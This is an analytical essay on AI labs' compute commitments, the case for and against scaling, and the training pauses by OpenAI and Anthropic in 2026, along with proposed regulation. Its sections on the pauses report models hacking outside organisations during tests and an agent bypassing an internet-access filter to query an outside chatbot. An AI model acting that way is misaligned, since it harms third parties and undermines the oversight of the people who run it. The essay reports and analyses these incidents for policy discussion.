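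Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments have grown almost every month. In September, a confidential draft of its prospectus showed at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel or would owe even if it used less, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The public version in October gave no total, and outsiders estimated up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that this sum mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. An updated prospectus then gave a total of $895.4 billion through 2045, which Muppidi and Huang describe as largely impossible to back out of.

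| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or committed compute | $600–856 billion, depending on the source | $895.4 billion through 2045 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Latest published operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion (third quarter) | Profit of $974 million (second quarter) |

Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* cites The Wall Street Journal for the OpenAI results. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It is counting on revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027.

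Anthropic has a better ratio of revenue to compute. Its compute bill fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, The Indian Express reports. Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI* that compute cost Anthropic $2.51 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. But its margins shrank in the third quarter as it spent more on compute, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, and most of the capacity it has ordered has not yet been delivered. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year.

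### The case against scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to turn OpenAI towards large clusters, has since become a critic of relying on them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that scaling had crowded out other ideas, so that many companies were doing the same thing.

Competition could produce that result even if every lab knew that new ideas were the better bet. Suppose scaling reliably makes a model 3% better each year, while an unusual idea has a 10% chance of making it 50% better and otherwise achieves nothing. The idea yields an average improvement of 5%, so a lab without rivals should try it. A leading lab with rivals would probably fall behind if it tried the idea, because the idea fails nine times out of ten, but it can keep its place by scaling like everyone else. Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, has no products to keep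 competitive, which makes a long bet on research easier.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to work on other approaches, thought that scaling language models would not bring real scientific progress and that its limits would quickly become clear, according to Hao. Many researchers agreed with him at least in part. In an early 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main professional bodies, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI.

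If the respondents to that survey expected progress to stall soon, they were wrong. Within two years of the survey, in addition to the gains on FrontierMath, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, as Mint reports.

But they may not have meant that. The survey was about existing methods, and labs have since changed their methods as well as their budgets, mainly by using far more reinforcement learning. It was also about AGI, which Demis Hassabis, among others, says nobody has built. The economist Raghuram Rajan writes in Mint that his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer. Rapid progress on mathematics is therefore stronger evidence against the prediction of an early stall than against the doubt about AGI.

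The success of scaling also does not refute Sutskever's complaint about ideas that nobody tried, because it cannot show what those ideas would have achieved.

### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek couldn't buy much compute but didn't simply fall behind, which suggests that labs don't buy compute only because models need it. American export rules kept the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, and DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rules.

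V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The same formula gives roughly twice as many for the Llama 3 model that Meta had released eight months earlier, and V3 was the stronger model. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at about $5.6 million, but that excludes earlier research and experiments, so it can't be compared with another lab's whole budget.

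DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He apparently saw efficiency as a way to cope with a chip shortage, not as a replacement for chips. Richer labs have less need to economise, but their models might not be much better as a result.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, across the field, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about 27 months.

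By the time a follower matches the leader's model, the leader will have moved on and will probably know the same tricks. If both labs adopt a method that makes every chip twice as useful, a leader with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. It can also test more ideas, since researchers have to train models to find out which methods work. Efficiency therefore helps a follower match old models more than it helps it take the lead, unless the follower keeps its best methods secret. Efficiency also gives every lab a reason to use more compute, because each chip now brings in more revenue.

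The Epoch researchers found that growth in compute contributed even more to progress than better methods did. This supports the view that labs scale because scaling works. But their data ended before the largest budgets, so they can't be used to judge whether the last $100 billion was well spent.

### Customers or competitors

Demand for AI explains today's spending much better than it explained OpenAI's first big clusters. Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to strong demand for AI. It grew 103% in the third quarter. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, telling analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Microsoft's October spending plan for 2026 was $5 billion lower than its July plan only because outside suppliers delivered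 capacity late.

Amazon and Microsoft both say they are comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier, yet together they plan to spend $390 billion in 2026, more than half of the total for the four giants. A wish to build AGI first is a poor explanation for that spending. Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' discussions of their results and found none at Amazon or Google, though executives facing nervous investors may prefer not to bring it up.

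Amazon, Google and Microsoft do compete for cloud customers. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity was here now. A cloud company with no competitors could build more slowly and keep its customers waiting, but Amazon's customers would go to Google or Microsoft. So rivalry still explains some of the hurry, but this is the kind of rivalry found in any fast-growing industry.

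Yet some of the cloud companies' largest customers are the labs. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, and Bernstein puts OpenAI's agreement with Amazon at about $138 billion, with such deals usually lasting five to eight years. Spread evenly, the two deals would bring Amazon $28–39 billion a year. Its cloud division had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), so the labs would provide 15–21% of its revenue at that pace. That amount equals more than half of the revenue the division added over the past year. To Amazon this is ordinary demand, but if the labs are buying the compute to beat each other, much of the cloud division's growth comes from the race.

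Anthropic's accounts show how one lab divides its compute. The table uses estimates by Tom's Hardware for free users and for research.

| Anthropic's compute costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Serving free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
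| All compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in 2026, and research accounted for more than 70% of the increase since 2025. At the time, Anthropic was telling investors that customers wanted more than it could supply, and when its programming tool became popular, it limited free use and raised some prices. A company trying only to maximize this year's sales would have moved chips from research to customers.

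Even without rivals, Anthropic would have some reason to invest in better models, because they attract new customers. But most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, and customers want the latest model partly because competitors offer something nearly as good. If Anthropic stopped training, its current business would look very profitable for a few months. After paying for serving, sales partners and marketing, it kept 66 cents of every dollar of revenue, or about $10.7 billion in the half-year. It spent more than half of that on compute for training and research. A monopolist would have taken less of a risk by spending less, though we don't know how much it would have spent.

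Anthropic cites both reasons for scaling. In its prospectus, as quoted by Muppidi and Huang, the company ties its "ability to remain at the frontier" to securing enough compute for all its work, including serving customers. It also has to order capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, and Amodei has called the amount it will need a "cone of uncertainty". This makes it even harder to infer a motive from the contracts, because a lab that expects revenue to grow tenfold would sign much the same ones as a lab determined to outspend its rivals.

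Meta is the clearest case of spending ahead of demand. Its data centres mainly serve its own products, so it can't cite waiting cloud customers as evidence of demand, as Microsoft can. According to Fitzgerald, Meta says its Muse model takes a lot of compute to run and must become more than ten times as cost-efficient and earn more revenue before it turns a profit. Zuckerberg's argument from regret explains Meta's spending better than present sales do. OpenAI falls between Microsoft and Meta. It has far more AI revenue than Meta, but its operating loss is larger than that revenue.

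Rajan thinks demand for AI is partly a result of labs' spending, as well as a cause of it. He argues that labs spend so much on training because they hope for a permanent lead, distrust one another and fear China, and that the bills then force them to find revenue quickly. He gives the example of Ode, a joint venture through which Anthropic sends its engineers into other companies to help them use AI. If he is right, rising sales don't prove that demand caused the spending, because the spending has led labs to create demand.

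Competition between suppliers also adds to the spending. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. UA.News reports that Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic can't pay. An analyst at D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom needs to offer such terms to compete with Nvidia. With this guarantee, Anthropic can order more compute than lenders might otherwise have financed.

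A fall in demand would distinguish between these explanations better than the boom has. In December 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared alongside a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that continues and labs cut their orders in line with their sales, customer demand was probably driving most of the spending, but fear of rivals will be the better explanation if labs keep buying while sales disappoint.

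## Whether a lab can slow down alone: the pauses of 2026

If competition leaves labs no choice but to race, a lab that slows down alone should soon lose customers, staff or its place among the leading labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down more than once in 2026. What they stopped and what they lost by doing so give some idea of how strong the pressure is.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

The year began with evidence that competitive pressure is strong. Since 2023 Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put it. The original policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards it required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic could not put the next set of safeguards in place in time, it would pause both development and deployment.

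On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that takes rivals into account. It now promises to delay development for safety only while it has a significant lead, so it can carry on if a competitor is ahead or close behind. It also publishes safety plans and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors, so these terms applied during the pauses that followed.

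An Anthropic executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The new terms fit this explanation, because they keep a promise for the times when Anthropic is ahead. A company that simply wanted more freedom, and was using its rivals as an excuse, would have had no need to keep that promise. The old pledge was also less firm than it looked, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if other developers made no similar promise.

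In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude but held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Dario Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

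### What the labs stopped

Within six months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its training, and so did OpenAI.

| Lab and date | Trigger | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on another company in July | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Two weeks for the first; the large run waited until 28 August |
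| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Break-ins by Claude during hacking tests | Riskier training tasks and outside hacking tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that got around internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date given |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
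| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | Concern about misuse | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |
| Anthropic, November | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model to help build later ones | 14 days per model |

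The August pauses followed attacks by the labs' own models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

*Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's August halt. The company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, but not all its research. It launched GPT-6 Astra six days after it started the large run. The pause may have delayed Astra a little, but OpenAI still released one of the strongest models of the year.

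Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic's pause as covering the training of unreleased models. The company's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), describes a narrower pause covering higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed the pause.

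OpenAI's September pause was much broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

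By 30 November, OpenAI was writing about the pause in the past tense. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives neither the length of the pause nor a figure for the cost. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept selling its existing products, and in October it published hundreds of mathematics papers written by a model it had not released.

OpenAI gave up sales of a nearly finished product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its own researchers had raised concerns about the model, KTVU reports. The decision is stronger evidence of restraint than the two-week pause in August, because a finished model starts to lose value as soon as competitors release better ones. A lab can more easily wait for better safeguards before training a model that is a year from sale.

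### How much Anthropic gave up

Amodei says Anthropic delayed its next model to hold itself to a higher standard, not because anything had gone wrong. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had already moved dozens of people from its training and model-serving teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and that well over 100 more were to follow. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing environments to make its models' weights harder to steal.

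He calls six weeks "very substantial", and in this race it is. The median model to top Epoch AI's index has stayed there for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could make Anthropic lose most of its typical time in first place. The delay would matter less in competition with China. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size.

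The real delay is also somewhat shorter. Smaller-scale research is continuing, and Amodei expects it to recover part, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

Even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, it would still progress faster over a year than it did in 2025. In November METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic worked at double speed for 46 weeks and stopped for six, it would make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks, or 77% more than in a full year at the old speed.

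The 14-day wait is a more direct attempt to slow the process that METR measured. Safety research is exempt, so Anthropic can still use a new model to study alignment. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Delaying internal use could set a lab back more in the race than delaying sales, because the lab can't use the model to help build its next one.

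But Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a lab finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves it 76 days to use each model in building the next, a 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none.

The difference between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the legal wait of 60 to 90 days may be the best available clue to how much rivals affect Anthropic's decisions. If competition explains all of it, Anthropic is willing to wait alone for between a sixth and a quarter of the time it would wait if everyone had to. But the two periods aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic's wait applies to every new model that advances the frontier, while the legal one would apply to much more capable models. Amodei also says Anthropic may lengthen its wait, so the company could be starting with a short trial.

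### What the rivals did

Google sped up its releases. It brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Programming tools are a large part of Anthropic's business, so Google was improving in the market where a pause could hurt Anthropic most.

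Google's Gemini models hacked three companies during tests in May, KTVU reports, but Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for pacing that month, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google's conduct is closer to Gan's model, in which rivals barely respond to one careful lab, than to the prediction that a committed firm will lead the others to slow down.

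Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). If his account is accurate, even a company that was behind and saw no need for a common slowdown could put off a launch. Meta had a recent reason for caution, since Muse had broken into another company's systems during a badly configured test that summer.

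Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could keep new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Doing so would protect the public from misuse but would not slow recursive self-improvement, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

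OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in August in response to incidents in July. OpenAI announced its pause less than two weeks before Anthropic disclosed one of its own, so the two probably overlapped, and each lab probably lost less ground to its closest rival than it would have by stopping alone. The later pauses are a better test of whether a lab can slow down alone, because OpenAI was still holding back its most capable models when Google began its run of releases, and Anthropic delayed its next model after seeing those releases.

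### Whether the pausing labs paid for it

Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares sold for $83 in the listing on 19 November, fell to $73.85 by the 25th and recovered to about $92 by the last close before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. That day they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. Since most of the recovery came before the announcement, investors may have bought for reasons unrelated to the delay. They may also have expected it, because Anthropic had disclosed a training delay before the listing. OpenAI has no similar daily measure because its shares don't trade publicly.

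Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", but he gave no figure. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, when it paused some training. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to weak models and a strong Astra, which is a more likely explanation than the pause because customers pay for models that a lab has already finished. If the November delay hurts sales, the effect should appear when the next Claude arrives late, probably in 2027.

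The effect on staff is harder to see. Moving more than 100 people out of other work disrupts that work, although they are only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce. Pauses could help a lab keep people who, like Jacob Coxon, object to the race, but someone who joined to build the most capable model may not want to spend the winter repairing security systems. Public evidence doesn't yet show which effect is larger.

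### Two proposals on the same day

Amodei had set out a plan for pacing in September. Labs would admit outside evaluators, agree on safety standards and limits within democratic countries, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He said such limits would not mean stopping. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. He warned that within six to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet.

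Sam Altman agreed that labs should move more slowly than they could. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a project is safe, before major reinforcement-learning runs. He thought labs could act without waiting for a new law or an exemption from competition law.

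On 30 November both companies asked for something more binding. Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts:

- Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, including models they use only internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and audit the labs.
- Evaluators inside each lab would have access similar to an employee's.
- A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
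- Regulators could block training or deployment when a model reached a new level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay. They want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. Those limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Labs would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing.

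| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Congress | Shared standards, with society deciding how far AI may exceed people |
| Who checks | Public agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside labs | Not stated |
| What happens to a lab that doesn't comply | Regulators can stop training or deployment | Not stated |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also points out the gaps shown in the table's last two rows. OpenAI's earlier proposals gave governments a larger role. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability and an international authority that could inspect labs. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, again proposed an international body that could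 slow development in June 2026.

OpenAI's thresholds would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity is better. It equals e raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. OpenAI has begun publishing its own results even though competitors could learn from them.

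Perplexity alone would be a weak basis for a speed limit. Pachocki admits that the measure is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a limit based on it might have missed much of the jump from GPT-4o to o1. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. But OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

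Both companies want rules for everyone because a lab that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so and cannot tell whether its competitors are slowing down too. OpenAI says it has been making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

Such rules again raise the charge of regulatory capture, because they could protect the two companies from newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that only labs with many lawyers could cope with Amodei's law. He also says Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce it.

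However, some details of the law would hurt Anthropic. A long wait before using new models in research would most harm the labs whose AI contributes most to their work, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is one of them. Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the law, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. A company seeking only protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

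On thezvi, Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that the first parts would constrain a determined lab, because labs could write risk reports that satisfied the law without revealing much. He says Anthropic already prepares one set of documents for California's law and another for its own policy. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, which would help show how much rivalry matters to Anthropic. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states, but also because he values AI's benefits and believes that labs can build it safely. He might therefore want to continue even if all his rivals stopped.

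### What the White House accord leaves out

Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it does not limit the pace of AI development. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

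The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. According to Scripps News, Amodei's proposals would add mandatory testing, measures against recursive self-improvement and stronger risk assessments that cover models labs use internally. A company could appoint an auditor and a committee, meet the accord's terms, and still train its next model as fast as it liked. The accord therefore does little to help a lab that fears falling behind if it is careful.

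Trump had also rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's proposed law would need support from at least one government that was publicly hostile to the idea, and his plan for global coordination would need support from both the US and China.

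### Three explanations, and what they predict for 2027

One explanation is that competitive pressure is weaker than lab leaders claim. OpenAI and Anthropic paused several times, and neither has suffered a loss that outsiders can clearly trace to a pause. Anthropic's November delay supports this view best, because the company says no incident forced it. But most of the pauses were too short or too recent to show how much a serious slowdown would hurt a lab. If the pressure is weak, we would expect labs to take longer pauses in 2027 without waiting for something to go wrong. We would also expect Anthropic to lengthen its 14-day wait without a law requiring it, and to stay cautious even if a competitor gets well ahead.

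A second possibility is that the pressure is strong, but companies with enough money and a good position can resist it for a few weeks. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic makes about $7.8 billion in sales every six weeks. If a late model cost it a tenth of that, the loss would be about $0.8 billion, or 1% of the $81 billion it raised in its listing. The tenth is only a guess, but the loss would have to be many times larger to threaten the company. OpenAI is less able to absorb a delay because it still spends more cash than it takes in, although investors are willing to cover its losses.

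This explanation fits Anthropic's policy of delaying only while it has a lead. It predicts that pauses will remain short, that Anthropic will end its own sooner if Google or OpenAI pulls ahead, and that labs with less money or a weaker position will pause less often. A long voluntary pause by a company that was losing customers would be strong evidence against this explanation.

The labs may also have paused in response to incidents, public opinion or the prospect of regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training after their models attacked other organisations, and OpenAI stopped again after the agent's escape in September. A company in that position has to reassure customers and officials as well as fix the fault. Anthropic's November measures did not follow a new incident, but they came after months of public alarm and with a proposal for a law, so this explanation could still apply.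 It fits Google less well, because Google had similar incidents and kept releasing models.

If incidents and politics are the main cause of the pauses, we should expect pauses in 2027 to follow new accidents and to be rare if there are few. We should expect Google to pause too if it has a serious, well-publicised incident. We should also expect labs that adopted precautions mainly to influence Congress to relax them if a law becomes unlikely, and labs that expect strict rules to start complying early.

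Incidents best explain when most of the pauses began, while money and a strong position help explain why these two labs were able to pause. Anthropic has promised to extend its current delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. All three explanations will remain possible if it resumes on time, but if it keeps waiting after a competitor has taken a clear lead, it will be much harder to defend the claim that labs have no choice.
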